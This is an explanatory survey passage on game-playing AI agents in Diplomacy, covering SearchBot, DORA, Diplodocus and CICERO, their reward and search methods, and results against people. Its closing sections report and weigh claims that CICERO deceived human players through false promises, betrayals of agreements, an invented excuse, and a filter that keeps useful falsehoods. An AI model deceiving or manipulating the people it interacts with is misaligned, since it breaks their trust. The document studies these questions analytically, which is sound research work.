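A power's expected reward is a weighted average of its share over the whole game, with about 40 percent of the weight on the first ten dates. Owning a center on even one of those dates adds a little to that reward. Anthony and colleagues gave no reward at the moment of capture, but an agent that could predict its reward perfectly would still value each center from the first year a draw was possible.

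The researchers used random draws to keep games about as long as human games and to give agents an incentive to survive when they were unlikely to win. Draw-size scoring would have served both purposes without rewarding additional centers. They used it for the human games that trained the first value network and for test games that ran out of time. The agents therefore trained mainly under one scoring rule and were tested under another. Their test scores show that they won and survived more often, but not whether they held more centers when they didn't win.

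The closest thing to an experiment on rewarding captures is DeepMind's own version of A2C, which used the random draws and no local reward. Its best version scored 18.7 percent against six copies of the imitation agent it started from, while DipNet's self-play agent scored 15.1 percent against six copies of its own starting point. Both gains were modest, so the point for every capture was probably not what limited DipNet's self-play. However, the two teams used different networks, and the comparison covers scores, not the number of centers the agents took.

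Even with an equal payment for survivors, the agents would have started with a strong human bias toward expansion. When Anthony and colleagues trained their imitation policy, they left out the orders of every power that finished with fewer than seven centers. For most powers, the policy therefore copied only players who had more than doubled their starting number. FPPI-2 then took half its candidate orders from this policy throughout training. The value network affected the choice among those candidates, but not which orders were on the list.

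Three variants reduced this influence by training without the human candidates and taking all their candidates from the newest policy. Two of them were among the strongest against other DeepMind agents, but against six copies of DipNet the three scored only 13.2 to 14.3 percent, no better than the one-seventh share expected of an equal player. Anthony and colleagues suggest that human candidates keep an agent closer to the human style of play, which helps it play among agents that share that style. Even these three variants started from the network that imitated people, so their results can't show what an agent would do if it had never seen a human game.

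## Do agents trained without human games still expand, and can they find allies?

An agent that has never seen a human game has to learn that centers are worth taking. Researchers at Facebook (now Meta) trained such an agent, DORA, in 2021. The earlier SearchBot and the later Diplodocus both used human games. SearchBot looks for improvements on human moves, while Diplodocus trained by self-play but was penalized for departing from human play. All three agents play without messages and aim for a high sum-of-squares score.

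### SearchBot looks ahead from human moves

SearchBot, the agent in *Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search*, combines an imitation policy with search. The policy learned from 46,148 games on webDiplomacy, copying only players with above-average ratings. Unlike DeepMind's imitation policy, it also learned from powers that finished with few centers, because a program that plans ahead has to predict losing players too. A value network, trained on the same games, predicts each player's final sum-of-squares share. SearchBot did no self-play training, so how much it values a center depends on how well people in similar positions went on to score.

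On each turn, the program lists each power's most likely sets of orders, usually up to five sets per unit. It then looks for an approximate *Nash equilibrium* among these candidates, a set of policies in which no player could do better by changing only its own. DeepMind's method improves one power's orders while holding the others' fixed, whereas SearchBot lets all seven powers adjust to each other.

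It does this by *regret matching*. In each of several hundred or several thousand rounds, the program samples orders for every power and works out how much better each candidate would have done than the power's current mixture of candidates. If $\pi^t(a)$ is the probability of candidate $a$ in round $t$, and $v(a,a_{-i}^t)$ is its estimated score against the other powers' sampled orders, its running regret is

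$$R^{t+1}(a)=R^t(a)+v(a,a_{-i}^t)-\sum_{a'}\pi^t(a')\,v(a',a_{-i}^t).$$

In the next round, candidates with positive regret get probabilities in proportion to it, and the rest get zero. In the last section's made-up estimates for France, advancing to Burgundy with support scored 0.16 if Germany held and 0.17 if Germany also moved there. Advancing without support scored 0.20 and 0.15. France starts with equal probabilities. If Germany holds in the first sample, the regret is −0.02 for the supported advance and 0.02 for the unsupported one, so France switches entirely to the unsupported advance. If Germany moves to Burgundy in the next two samples, both regrets reach 0.02 and France returns to equal probabilities. Germany adjusts to France in the same way.

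To estimate a score, the program applies the candidate orders, lets the imitation policy play two or three more turns for all players, and then uses the value network. In a sample search of the opening turn, France's policy had an expected score of 21.6 percent, but ordering all French units to hold scored 6.9 percent. Missing one spring's moves shouldn't lower the score that much. Some people who order every unit to hold in 1901 may have abandoned the game, in which case the low estimate partly reflects their later absence.

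SearchBot played 116 anonymous games against people on webDiplomacy, with 16 wins, 43 draws and 57 losses. Its average score was 26.6 percent, compared with 14.3 percent for an average player, and it ranked 17th of 901 no-press players on the site. A single SearchBot scored 51.1 percent against six copies of DipNet, and 69.3 percent in 25 games against six copies of Albert. Two leading human players, Doug Moore and Marvin Fried, played 35 games to look for weaknesses, with one of them facing six SearchBots in each game. They averaged 5.7 percent, down from 39.1 percent against DipNet.

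The webDiplomacy games also suggest that SearchBot tended to finish its draws with more centers than the players it shared them with. Most of these games split draws equally, but rescoring them all by sum-of-squares raises SearchBot's average to 30.9 percent. If a win counts as 100 percent and a loss as zero, its draws were worth about 35 percent on average under the rules in force and 46 percent under sum-of-squares. The researchers contributed to this because they submitted its draw votes by hand. They voted for a draw only when SearchBot had gone two years without gaining a center, or when its expected score from playing on was lower than from an immediate draw.

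### Attacking an ally while a leader wins

SearchBot's worst flaw was that, late in the game, it sometimes kept attacking players whose help it needed to stop another power that was about to win. Andrew Goff, a three-time world champion who commented on seven of its games, describes one in which SearchBot, playing France, needed to help Italy and stop attacking Germany around 1906. It never did, and another player reached 18 centers. Goff blames "AI greed" and suggests that the researchers look at the reward.

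The reward probably isn't the main reason SearchBot fails to help stop another power's solo. A solo by another power leaves it with nothing under sum-of-squares, so helping to prevent one would protect its own score. Gray and colleagues, who built the program, confirmed one cause, which is that in some positions none of the candidate orders could have prevented the loss. All the candidates then look about equally bad, and attacking an ally seems to do no harm. They also suspect that the program had too few late positions to learn from. And since it sees only the board and the most recent orders, it may predict poorly how other players will respond to an attack.

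In a game where SearchBot played Russia, by contrast, Goff thought that it and the Turkish player had successfully signaled an alliance through their orders in 1903. SearchBot later built a fleet in Sevastopol when an army would have been more useful, which warned Turkey of an attack. Russia had seven centers by the end of 1901, which Goff attributes to its neighbors all heading in other directions. These are one expert's remarks on a few games chosen because they were interesting. The researchers did not measure how fast SearchBot usually expanded or how often it turned on a partner.

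### DORA had no games to copy

Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, kept the search but removed the human games. Their agent, DORA, started with random network weights. It got no points for captures during a game, only a score at the end, which was the full score for a solo win or a sum-of-squares share for a draw.

In a short first stage, the search chose among random legal orders, and the value network learned to predict how such games ended. In the main stage, a policy network proposed 50 sets of orders for each power, regret matching found an approximate equilibrium, and the game moved on. The networks then learned from the result of the search. Before the end of a game, and leaving out discounting, the value of a position $s$ changes by the rule

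$$V(s)\leftarrow(1-\alpha)V(s)+\alpha\sum_{a}\sigma(a)\,V(f(s,a)),$$

where $\sigma(a)$ is the equilibrium probability of a combination of all the players' orders, $f(s,a)$ is the position it leads to, and $\alpha$ controls the speed of learning. The final score works its way back through the game like this. If 12 centers on the last turn are worth more than eight, positions that lead to 12 centers come to be worth more, and eventually so does a spring move toward a neutral center. Sum-of-squares makes this easier to learn, because a drawn game gives more to the larger powers even if nobody yet plays well enough to win.

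An agent trained without human examples may also never find a good move. In one game against a person, an early version of the agent played France and had an army in Tyrolia, next to Austria's home centers. Austria had more than four million valid sets of orders, and only two of them could drive the army out. The agent had considered neither, but human players soon found them. To discover such moves, DORA takes a promising set of orders, picks a random place on the map, and changes the orders of the units around it. During training, it tries 1,000 such changes and adds the best one to its candidates if it raises the expected score enough. The method is adapted from one called double oracle.

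Bakhtin and colleagues first trained DORA on a popular two-player variant, France against Austria, which uses the whole map and still requires 18 centers to win. Five of the variant's top players, including the first-ranked, played 26 games against it and could practice beforehand. DORA won all 13 games as Austria and averaged 73 percent as France, the harder side. Its overall score was 87 percent, or 78 percent after correcting for luck in its random choices among orders.

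These games are good evidence that expansion does not depend on human examples. Each side starts with three centers, so DORA could win only by learning to take at least 15 more. A decided game gave the winner one point and the loser nothing, so early captures helped DORA only if they led to a win, or to a draw in the few games that reached a stalemate. But winning meant holding 18 centers, so the result can't show whether DORA would have sought territory for a goal unrelated to it.

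The seven-player version is weaker evidence here because sum-of-squares scoring also rewarded centers in a draw. It still learned to compete for centers without human help, scoring 22.8 percent when one DORA played six copies of DipNet. An agent trained from scratch with draw-size scoring would have been a useful comparison, but Bakhtin and colleagues did not train one.

### Why self-play works for two players but not for seven

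In a two-player zero-sum game, whatever one player gains the other loses. Let $u(x,y)$ be France's expected score when France uses policy $x$ and Austria uses policy $y$. Von Neumann's minimax theorem states that, if players can randomize,

$$\max_x\min_y u(x,y)=\min_y\max_x u(x,y)=v.$$

France therefore has a policy that earns at least $v$ on average against any Austrian play, human or otherwise. If self-play finds that policy, France doesn't need to have practiced against a person. There may be several such policies, but Anthony and colleagues point out that they are interchangeable, so the two players' policies don't need to match.

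Bakhtin and colleagues prove that a simplified version of DORA's method finds an equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games. The proof assumes that the program considers every legal order, visits every position infinitely often and gradually slows its learning. The real DORA considers only a tiny fraction of the orders, and the guarantee doesn't fully apply to it. A program trained to beat the two-player DORA won 90.5 percent of its games against it, or 85.8 percent when DORA also looked for new orders during play.

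With seven players, even a perfect equilibrium guarantees much less. The points still add up to a fixed total, but France and Germany can both gain at England's expense. An equilibrium policy only has to be the best reply to what the other six players do in that equilibrium. Suppose England has an army in Belgium, France has one in Burgundy, Germany has one in the Ruhr, and both France and Germany want England out.

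| | Germany supports a French attack | Germany attacks |
|---|---|---|
| France attacks | France takes Belgium | Standoff; England stays |
| France supports a German attack | Nobody attacks; England stays | Germany takes Belgium |

If France and Germany would each rather see the other in Belgium than leave England there, there are two equilibria, one in which France attacks and one in which Germany does. Self-play could settle on either. An agent that learned the first will fail against players who follow the second in the situations where cooperation should have helped, although neither side has made a tactical mistake. More self-play won't fix this, because the agent's copies follow the same equilibrium it does.

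*Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) compares this to language. Agents that could exchange free-form messages but had no human examples would almost certainly not end up speaking English.

Six-player poker is a possible counterexample, since programs trained by self-play have beaten professionals at it. Anthony and colleagues explain that Diplomacy is different because poker players often fold until only two remain, which rarely happens in Diplomacy, and because the rules of poker forbid collusion.

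### DORA among strangers

Bakhtin and colleagues tested the seven-player DORA in games with one copy of one agent and six copies of another. They also trained a second DORA from a different random start, and a *human-started agent* that used DORA's method but began with networks trained on human games. During training, the human-started agent took all its candidate orders from the imitation policy. An agent as strong as its six opponents would score 14.3 percent, and the standard errors are at most 2.4 points.

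| One agent | Six opponents | Average score of the one |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | DipNet | 22.8% |
| DipNet | DORA | 0.0% |
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| Human-started agent | SearchBot | 36.3% |
| Human-started agent | DORA | 3.2% |
| DORA | Human-started agent | 2.2% |
| DORA | Second DORA | 7.5% |
| Second DORA | DORA | 3.2% |

Outsiders scored very poorly among six DORAs, and DORA scored poorly among six SearchBots. Skill alone can't explain this, because the human-started agent did far better than DORA among SearchBots but still scored only 3.2 percent among DORAs. The clearest case is the two DORAs, which were trained with the same method and should have been about equally strong. Each got roughly half an equal share or less among copies of the other, apparently because they had learned different ways of playing together.

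Longer training could make the problem worse, and starting from human play was not enough to keep an agent close to it. The human-started agent scored 36.3 percent among SearchBots after 50,000 training updates and 28.4 percent after 300,000. A version that also updated its source of candidate orders had fallen to 18.6 percent by then.

The table doesn't show what DORA's copies did for each other. Seven identical agents average one seventh of the points each, whether they form long alliances or fight constantly. Outsiders' low scores suggest that the copies coordinated somehow, but this may have been as simple as each one knowing where the others would defend. Bakhtin and colleagues measured only scores in these games, not support orders, attacks on recent partners or centers gained per year, so it is unknown whether DORA expanded faster or slower than agents trained to imitate people.

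The later paper by Bakhtin and colleagues has some evidence on DORA's style. A retrained DORA played 50 tournament games, each with six people. It averaged 13 percent, close to an equal share, and ranked 32nd of the 43 participants who had played at least five games. Three expert players then each reviewed seven games by each of the tournament's four agents, without knowing which agent was which. All three criticized DORA for picking fights. One said it attacked too many players at once and didn't consider that they would turn against it. Another saw some good support orders meant as signals but thought DORA did not allow for people holding grudges. In one game as France, it attacked Italy when Italy was its only ally.

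DORA's training could explain the misjudgment about grudges. It trained against copies of itself that chose orders based on their expected score, so it would rarely have met a player who took revenge even when that lowered the player's own score. If so, the behavior the experts saw reflected poor predictions about people as much as a strong drive for territory. An agent pursues centers poorly if it attacks an ally while it still needs that ally's help to gain them.

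### Diplodocus stays close to human play

Bakhtin and colleagues introduced Diplodocus in the 2022 paper to keep the benefits of self-play while staying close to human conventions. It started from networks trained to imitate the players in about 46,000 webDiplomacy games, and then trained much as DORA did. The main change was in the search, where each player maximizes its expected sum-of-squares score minus a penalty that grows as its policy moves away from the imitation policy. A weight sets the size of the penalty. CICERO also uses this formula, which is called piKL.

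Suppose people choose one set of orders a hundred times as often as another. With a weight of 0.1, the agent is equally likely to choose either set only if the rarer one has an expected score 46 percentage points higher. The required difference falls to 4.6 points with a weight of 0.01 and to about 0.05 with 0.0001. An agent with a high weight therefore plays almost as people do, and lowering the weight lets it depart from human play for smaller gains.

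Diplodocus uses several weights because people differ in how closely they follow convention. Diplodocus-Low trained with a mixture of 0.0001 and 0.1, and Diplodocus-High with a mixture of 0.01 and 0.1. During play, both versions assume that the other powers' weights are between 0.0001 and 0.1, but use 0.0001 for their own orders after the first turn. This low weight lets Diplodocus choose almost any orders that raise its score. It mainly uses the human games to predict what its neighbors will do, including when they might help.

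The penalty made a large difference in games among programs. Bakhtin and colleagues filled the seven seats at random from the agent under test and a set of mostly human-like opponents. Diplodocus-Low scored 29 percent and Diplodocus-High 28 percent. An agent that also started from human games but had no penalty scored 15 percent, and DORA scored 13 percent.

In the tournament, 62 people played 200 games, with six people and one agent in each game. Each agent played 50 games. The people knew that one of the seven players was a program, but not which one. From 1909 on, a game could end at the start of any year with a probability that the players knew, and the agents had trained with the same rule.

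| Agent | Average score | Rank by Elo rating |
|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | 27% ± 4% | 1 |
| Diplodocus-Low | 26% ± 4% | 3 |
| BRBot | 23% ± 4% | 6 |
| DORA | 13% ± 3% | 32 |

BRBot learned a best response to the imitation policy, so it trained against human-like players who never adjusted to it. The margins in the table are standard errors, which are too large to show that Diplodocus is better than the best human players, or even better than BRBot. A contractor also ended many of the first 80 or so games too early. The gap between Diplodocus and DORA is much larger, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the penalty, because Diplodocus also started from networks trained on human games.

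All the experts said they would most like to cooperate with one of the two Diplodocus agents, but they agreed on little else. One expert thought Diplodocus-Low was exceptional, though sometimes too aggressive, while another thought it was very weak. The first expert liked how often it supported other players but noticed that it seemed to reconsider its alliances every turn, and so dropped some before benefiting from them.

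Opinions of Diplodocus-High were just as divided. One expert found it hard to work with and "very much in it for itself". Another praised it for letting weak allies survive when its units stood next to centers it could easily have taken. Taking those centers would normally have raised its immediate score under sum-of-squares, so the remark suggests restraint. The agent may have learned from human play, or from its own search, that a living ally was worth more than one or two extra centers. But Bakhtin and colleagues did not count how often it passed up such captures, and the expert who praised it also complained that in other games it tried to fight everyone.

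## When does CICERO keep an alliance, and when does it attack its ally?

CICERO plays full-press Diplomacy, so unlike Diplodocus it can agree on a joint attack with a neighbor before either writes any orders. But it recalculates its best orders after every message, and it keeps an alliance as long as its loyal orders have about as high an expected score as the best attack on the ally. If the attack's expected score is clearly higher, CICERO attacks. An advantage of one or two percent of the points in the game can be enough, even for an attack that people in the same position would rarely make.

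### How CICERO plays a turn

CICERO's two main parts are a planner that chooses orders and a language model that writes messages. Brown and colleagues trained the language model on 40,408 webDiplomacy games containing almost 13 million messages. The planner controls the language model through *intents*, which are planned orders for CICERO and for the player it is writing to. For example, if the intent is for CICERO to move into Bulgaria with the other player's support, the message may ask for that support.

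During each negotiation period, the program goes through these steps.

1. An imitation policy reads the board, the recent orders and CICERO's conversations, and predicts what people would order.
2. A search with piKL, the formula that kept Diplodocus close to human play, adjusts the predictions for what each player stands to gain.
3. The planner chooses the orders for CICERO that do best against the predicted orders of the other six players, with a small bonus for orders that people would be likely to choose.
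4. For the player CICERO is about to write to, the planner considers the orders that this player might plausibly agree to, and picks the ones that would help CICERO most.
5. The language model writes messages that fit both sets of orders, and a series of filters removes the bad ones.
6. The program plans again whenever CICERO sends or receives a message. At the deadline, it submits its latest orders.

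To teach the language model to follow an intent, the researchers had to label millions of human messages with the orders they referred to. They used a separate model that predicts orders from a conversation, because players lie and change their minds, which makes the orders they submitted unreliable labels. Before training this second model, they removed the five percent of turns that looked most deceptive, judged by how likely a complaint such as "you lied to me last turn" was to follow. The model then labeled each message as if the two players had just reached an agreement. If a human player falsely promised to support an attack on Belgium, the label would normally be the support order. The language model therefore learned to write such a promise when the plan includes the support.

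Expert players judged 93 percent of the language model's messages to be consistent with CICERO's plan, before any filtering, in 126 situations chosen because they were interesting. To catch inconsistent messages, one filter removes any message that would make CICERO's planned orders seem noticeably less likely to someone who read it. On a small test set, it removed 65 percent of the messages that contradicted the plan, but also 24 percent of those that did not.

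### Predicting whether an ally will stay loyal

Imitation alone would leave CICERO very easy to fool. In one position that Brown and colleagues examined, the imitation policy assigned a probability of about 94 percent to England convoying an army to Norway. Russia, which much preferred that the army go to Belgium, then thanked England for agreeing to send it there. England had not agreed to this, but the policy now assigned a probability of 85 percent to a convoy to Belgium. Human players usually send such thanks after a real agreement, so the policy had learned to treat the thanks as a sign of one.

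The search corrects for this by asking what each player would gain. Let $\pi_i$ be player $i$'s policy, $\pi_{-i}$ the policies of the others, $\tau_i$ the imitation policy and $u_i$ the player's expected final score. piKL assumes that the player maximizes

$$U_i(\pi_i,\pi_{-i})=u_i(\pi_i,\pi_{-i})-\lambda\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_i\,\|\,\tau_i),\qquad D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_i\,\|\,\tau_i)=\sum_a\pi_i(a)\ln\frac{\pi_i(a)}{\tau_i(a)}.$$

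The second term is the penalty for departing from human play, a weight $\lambda$ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two policies. In each round of the search, the player's policy moves toward

$$\pi_i(a)\propto\tau_i(a)\,e^{Q_i(a)/\lambda},$$

where $Q_i(a)$ is the average expected score of orders $a$ against what the others have played in the search so far.

Like Diplodocus, CICERO allows for differences between players, drawing each player's $\lambda$ from six values between 0.001 and 0.3. Suppose that after a friendly conversation the imitation policy considers a German attack on France 50 times less likely than peace, but the attack would raise Germany's expected score by five percentage points. With the largest $\lambda$, the probability of an attack is about 2 percent. With the two smallest, it is almost 100 percent. The average over all six is 49 percent, if the other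 players' orders stay fixed and we ignore CICERO's adjustment for how uncertain the position is. CICERO has no separate component for detecting lies in incoming messages, but in this case it would still predict roughly even odds of an attack despite the friendly conversation.

Messages are also private. If France and Germany are planning an attack on England, CICERO's prediction for England shouldn't depend on a conversation that England hasn't seen. CICERO therefore runs the search separately with each of the other six players, using only its conversation with that player. It then combines the six predictions in 1,000 samples. Because the other players may have made plans that CICERO can't see, it gives more weight to combinations of orders that tend to go together in human games.

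As a result, friendly chatter has little effect on CICERO. Brown and colleagues tested this in simulated games. Against six agents that only imitated people, sending about four times as many messages as usual raised CICERO's average score from 32.0 to 50.4 percent. Against six other CICEROs, a talkative CICERO scored 15.7 percent, not clearly better than an equal share of 14.3 percent.

### The price of a stab

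When CICERO chooses its own orders, it uses a single small weight. It submits the orders

$$a^*=\arg\max_a\left[u_i(a,\pi_{-i})+\lambda\ln\tau_i(a)\right],\qquad \lambda=0.003.$$

This is the piKL utility of a player who chooses one set of orders for certain, because the divergence is then $-\ln\tau_i(a)$. If $L$ is the best loyal set of orders and $A$ the best attack on an ally, CICERO prefers the attack when

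$$u_i(A,\pi_{-i})-u_i(L,\pi_{-i})>0.003\,\ln\frac{\tau_i(L)}{\tau_i(A)}.$$

Suppose the imitation policy gives the loyal orders a probability of 0.5 and the attack a probability of 0.01. The attack then needs an advantage of $0.003\ln 50$, or about 0.012. CICERO's value network expresses scores as shares of the total points, so this is 1.2 percentage points.

| Imitation probability of the loyal orders | Imitation probability of the attack | Extra expected score the attack needs |
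|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.5 points |
| 0.5 | 0.01 | 1.2 points |
| 0.5 | 0.001 | 1.9 points |
| 0.5 | 0.0001 | 2.6 points |

Each time the attack becomes ten times less likely as a human move, its penalty rises by only 0.7 points. The list of orders that CICERO considers is a stricter limit. For each player, it keeps only the sets of orders with the highest imitation probability, up to 35 of them, so it may never consider an attack that almost no person would make.

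A single center is often worth more than 1.2 points. In the earlier example of a last turn with 12, 10, 8 and 4 centers, the leader gains 6.8 points under sum-of-squares by taking a center from the 10-center player. The smallest power gains 2.9 points by taking one from the 8-center player. But a power with one center, in a game where the others have 16, 12 and 5, gains only 0.7 points by taking a center from the 5-center player. With a 1.2-point penalty for attacking an ally, CICERO would stay loyal there even if the capture were certain to succeed. Earlier in the game, the value network's estimate must also account for the new unit and a possible new enemy.

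Before the last turn, the decision usually depends on what the ally is likely to do. Suppose CICERO is playing France, with an army in Burgundy and an agreement with Germany to leave Munich alone. The loyal orders have an expected score of 20 percent. Attacking Munich gives 23.5 percent if the German army leaves and 17 percent if it stays. If CICERO estimates a 50 percent chance that the army leaves, the attack has an expected score of 20.25 percent, only 0.25 points more than loyalty, so France keeps its word. At an 85 percent chance, the expected score rises to about 22.5 percent and France attacks, having switched from loyalty at about 64 percent.

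Now suppose Germany writes that it trusts France and is sending the army in Munich to Tyrolia. The message could raise the chance that Munich is empty from 50 to 85 percent. It could also make the attack less typical of human play, because people don't usually attack somebody right after a friendly exchange. Even if the attack's imitation probability fell from 0.01 to 0.001, its penalty would rise only to 1.9 points, less than the 2.5 points France could now gain by attacking, so Germany's trusting message would lead France to attack.

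CICERO compares possible orders using only their expected score and how human-like they are. This comparison can lead it to keep an alliance or attack its ally, so it doesn't need a separate motive for betrayal. If the German army stays in Munich, CICERO keeps the alliance. It doesn't need a separate desire for territory either, because under sum-of-squares scoring every center it keeps until the end raises its score.

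The preference for human-like orders can also lead CICERO to attack an ally. If people in the same position would attack with a probability of 0.5 and stay loyal with a probability of 0.01, CICERO will attack even if that lowers its expected score by up to 1.2 points. Some of its attacks on allies could therefore be imitations of human ones. Brown and colleagues did not count how often CICERO attacked its allies, or work out how many of those attacks it would have made without this preference.

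### Trading positions that don't score

Brown and colleagues use a game to show how CICERO responds to messages. CICERO plays France and is fighting England, although both would do better if they stopped. It has just proposed that England focus on Russia while France focuses on Italy. The researchers compare what CICERO would do after three different replies from England.

In the first scenario, England offers to leave the English Channel if the French fleet goes back to the North Atlantic. CICERO, playing France, predicts an 85 percent chance that the English fleet will withdraw to the North Sea. CICERO withdraws its own fleet as agreed and starts moving armies away from the coast. In the second scenario, England says it can't trust France after so much fighting. CICERO predicts about a 90 percent chance of an English attack, so it uses the fleet to attack Edinburgh and leaves its armies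 on the coast.

In the third reply, England agrees to leave the Channel but wants France to move its armies out of Kiel and Holland. CICERO withdraws the fleet but keeps the armies on the coast, because leaving both places would make France too vulnerable.

Kiel, Holland and Edinburgh are supply centers, but the English Channel, the North Sea and the North Atlantic are not. France gives up a position from which it could attack Edinburgh, and in return England gives up one from which it could attack the French coast. The armies guarding that coast can now go elsewhere. CICERO makes the trade because its value network estimates a higher final score for France afterwards. It treats these sea provinces purely as means, mostly for gaining more centers or protecting the ones it has.

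### Forty games against people

CICERO played 40 anonymous games in an online league between August and October 2022. Players had five minutes to negotiate each turn, and games ended after the game year 1908 and used sum-of-squares scoring. CICERO's value network had learned to predict final scores from self-play games without messages.

CICERO's average score was 25.8 percent, compared with 12.4 percent for its 82 opponents. The two figures are not independent, because the seven players in each game divide a fixed total, and 12.4 percent is one sixth of what CICERO left. It ranked in the top 10 percent of participants who had played more than one game, and second of the 19 who had played at least five. Nine people in the league had a higher average, but six of them had played only once. CICERO also won an eight-game tournament within the league.

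The researchers checked whether talking had improved CICERO's coordination. For the positions in these games, they compared the orders it submitted with those it would have submitted at the start of the turn, before any messages. They also had Diplodocus-High choose orders for the same positions. The table gives averages per game.

| Orders | Supports for other powers' units | Effective supports, given or received | Supports for a move that the other power really made, given or received |
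|---|---|---|---|
| CICERO, after talking | 6.9 | 1.5 | 2.6 |
| CICERO, before talking | 5.8 | 1.1 | 2.1 |
| Diplodocus-High | 7.4 | 1.0 | 1.6 |
| Human opponents | 6.9 | 1.7 | 3.5 |

Conversation raised the number of coordinated moves by about a quarter, but people still coordinated more with each other than with CICERO. CICERO's higher scores must therefore come in large part from its choice of moves, not only from better alliances.

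Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, reach the same conclusion from 180 games in which all seven players were CICEROs. In each game, three of them could send messages and four could not. The best kind of message, restricted to plans for the game, brought an estimated 0.2 more centers than random messages from old games, with a margin of error that included zero. Playing as France instead of Russia brought 2.8 more centers. Messages may matter more when people are playing, but CICERO doesn't need them to play well.

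### Did CICERO lie?

Brown and colleagues write that they made CICERO "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners". Meta, where they worked, presents honesty as one of CICERO's tactics. The team answered questions on Reddit in December 2022 as MetaAI_Official, writing that CICERO may later choose a different move from one it has discussed, but "does not intentionally lie" to mislead an opponent.

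Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023), in *AI Deception*, dispute this. They read transcripts of CICERO's games and found what they call premeditated deception, betrayal and outright lies. When the journal version appeared in 2024, Park told Courthouse News that CICERO had systematically deceived human players. Others have repeated the charge, including *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a review of dangerous AI capabilities. Meta's statement on Reddit came before the paper, so it doesn't address the paper's particular cases.

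In the most serious case, CICERO played France and agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea. It then told England that it would defend England if anybody invaded there. After England accepted, CICERO told Germany that they were ready to attack. Park and colleagues argue that CICERO can't have changed its plans after making the promise, because it had already planned the attack with Germany.

The order of events rules out the simplest version of Meta's explanation, in which CICERO makes a sincere promise and later finds a better plan. But it doesn't show that the planner devised a false promise to trick England. CICERO plans orders only for the current turn. For later turns, the intent contains an imitation model's prediction of what people would do. A promise to defend somebody if a third power attacks may therefore have no plan behind it. Human players often send such reassurances, and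 the language model learned from their messages.

If the attack was already among CICERO's orders for that turn, the promise contradicted the intent and the filter should have caught it. In tests, the filter missed about a third of such contradictions. In these short games, CICERO also used a separate machine for its conversation with each player. A new message from Germany didn't interrupt the machine writing to England, so messages to England could be slightly out of date. The planned orders stored with each message would show which of these happened, but a transcript doesn't contain them.

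CICERO's message filter makes Meta's position harder to defend. Telling an ally about a planned attack would ruin the attack, so the filter screens for messages that give too much away. It estimates how each of eight candidate messages would change the recipient's orders and, as a result, CICERO's expected score. If the expected scores differ enough, it discards the three worst messages and chooses at random among the rest. Brown and colleagues set the threshold so that this would happen about 15 percent of the time.

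Suppose CICERO, playing France, plans to take Munich, and its language model writes one message that mentions the attack, one about Russia, and one that assures Germany of peace. The value filter would probably reject the message that mentions the attack, because Germany would defend Munich. The filter for contradictions should remove the false assurance, leaving only the message about Russia. If it misses the assurance, the value filter would probably keep it, because an unsuspecting Germany is good for France. CICERO's designers tried to prevent false statements about its orders but deliberately let it keep an attack secret, and the value filter that helps it do so also tends to keep useful falsehoods that the other filter misses.

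The examples of betrayal fit a change of plan better than an attack planned from the start. As France, CICERO agreed with England on a demilitarized zone and soon afterwards proposed to Germany that they attack England. As Austria, it attacked Russia despite a non-aggression agreement. When the Russian player asked why, CICERO replied that it had expected Russia to attack first. These agreements may have matched CICERO's plans when it made them, but its rule for choosing orders allowed it to break them later. Park and colleagues quote Mike Lewis, one of CICERO's developers, saying it would "never intentionally backstab" its allies. His claim is hard to reconcile with the rule, unless "intentionally" means that CICERO was already planning the attack when it made the promise.

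The outright lie, which had nothing to do with orders, came after CICERO's computers failed for ten minutes. When a player asked where it had been, it replied that it was on the phone with its girlfriend. People often chat about their lives during games, and the language model copied such remarks. The researchers blocked about 100 words and phrases to reduce them, but this one evidently got through. The planner had no representation of phones, girlfriends or excuses, so it can't have chosen the lie for its effect on the game.

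Park and colleagues are partly answering a different question from Meta. They define deception as systematically causing false beliefs to achieve something other than the truth, and say that a system needn't have beliefs or goals to do it. By that definition, the promise to England counts as deception if it belongs to a regular pattern that helps CICERO win, whether it came from the planner or from a tendency of the language model. But a few striking cases can't show how regular the pattern is, and Park and colleagues don't report what share of CICERO's promises were false or compare it with the share for people.

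They also suggest that CICERO learned to deceive despite training on truthful data, but the truthful subset was used only to train the model that labeled messages with orders. The language model learned from human messages in general, including lies. The order labels trained it to match its statements to planned orders, but provided no such guidance for statements about girlfriends, feelings or what a third player had said.

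### Counting broken promises

The transcripts are only examples, but Wongkamjan and colleagues collected measurements from 24 games. Each game had two to four people, with copies of CICERO in the other seats. The human players knew some of their opponents were programs. They marked each message they sent as true, false or neutral, and each one they received as true or false.

CICERO won 20 of the games, but it filled 99 of the 168 seats and would have won about 14 if all players had been equally good. Still, with each of the seven powers, CICERO finished with more centers on average than people did. As Turkey, for example, it averaged 6.9 centers and people averaged 1.1.

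To find broken promises, the researchers trained a program to turn messages into specific moves, then checked whether the sender had ordered those moves. If Germany agrees to move to Sweden and goes to Norway instead, that counts as a broken promise. The measure includes lies, honest mistakes and changes of plan that the sender didn't mention.

| Sender and recipient | Messages with a detected broken commitment |
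|---|---|
| Human to human | 1.5% |
| Human to CICERO | 1.2% |
| CICERO to human | 0.76% |
| CICERO to CICERO | 0.57% |

CICERO broke specific commitments about half as often per message as human players did, but the players marked 14.4 percent of its messages as lies, compared with 7.1 percent of messages from other people. They weren't good judges of lying, since they correctly identified only five of the lies that other people told them.

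The exact rates are unreliable. In a sample the researchers checked, only 51 percent of the broken commitments the program detected were real, and it missed 29 percent of the real ones. The comparison between people and CICERO could still be right if the program makes similar errors with both, but people may express their plans in ways that are harder to parse. The rates are also per message rather than per promise, so they depend on how often each side promises something specific.

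The program misses general promises. In one game, a human playing Italy accepted an alliance with CICERO's Turkey and then deceived it, but the program found no broken commitment because Italy had not named a move. It might also miss CICERO's assurance to England about the North Sea for the same reason. The figures support Meta's claim that CICERO is fairly reliable about its immediate orders, but they are much weaker evidence about vague or long-term assurances, which CICERO's planner doesn't control and which matter more to an alliance.

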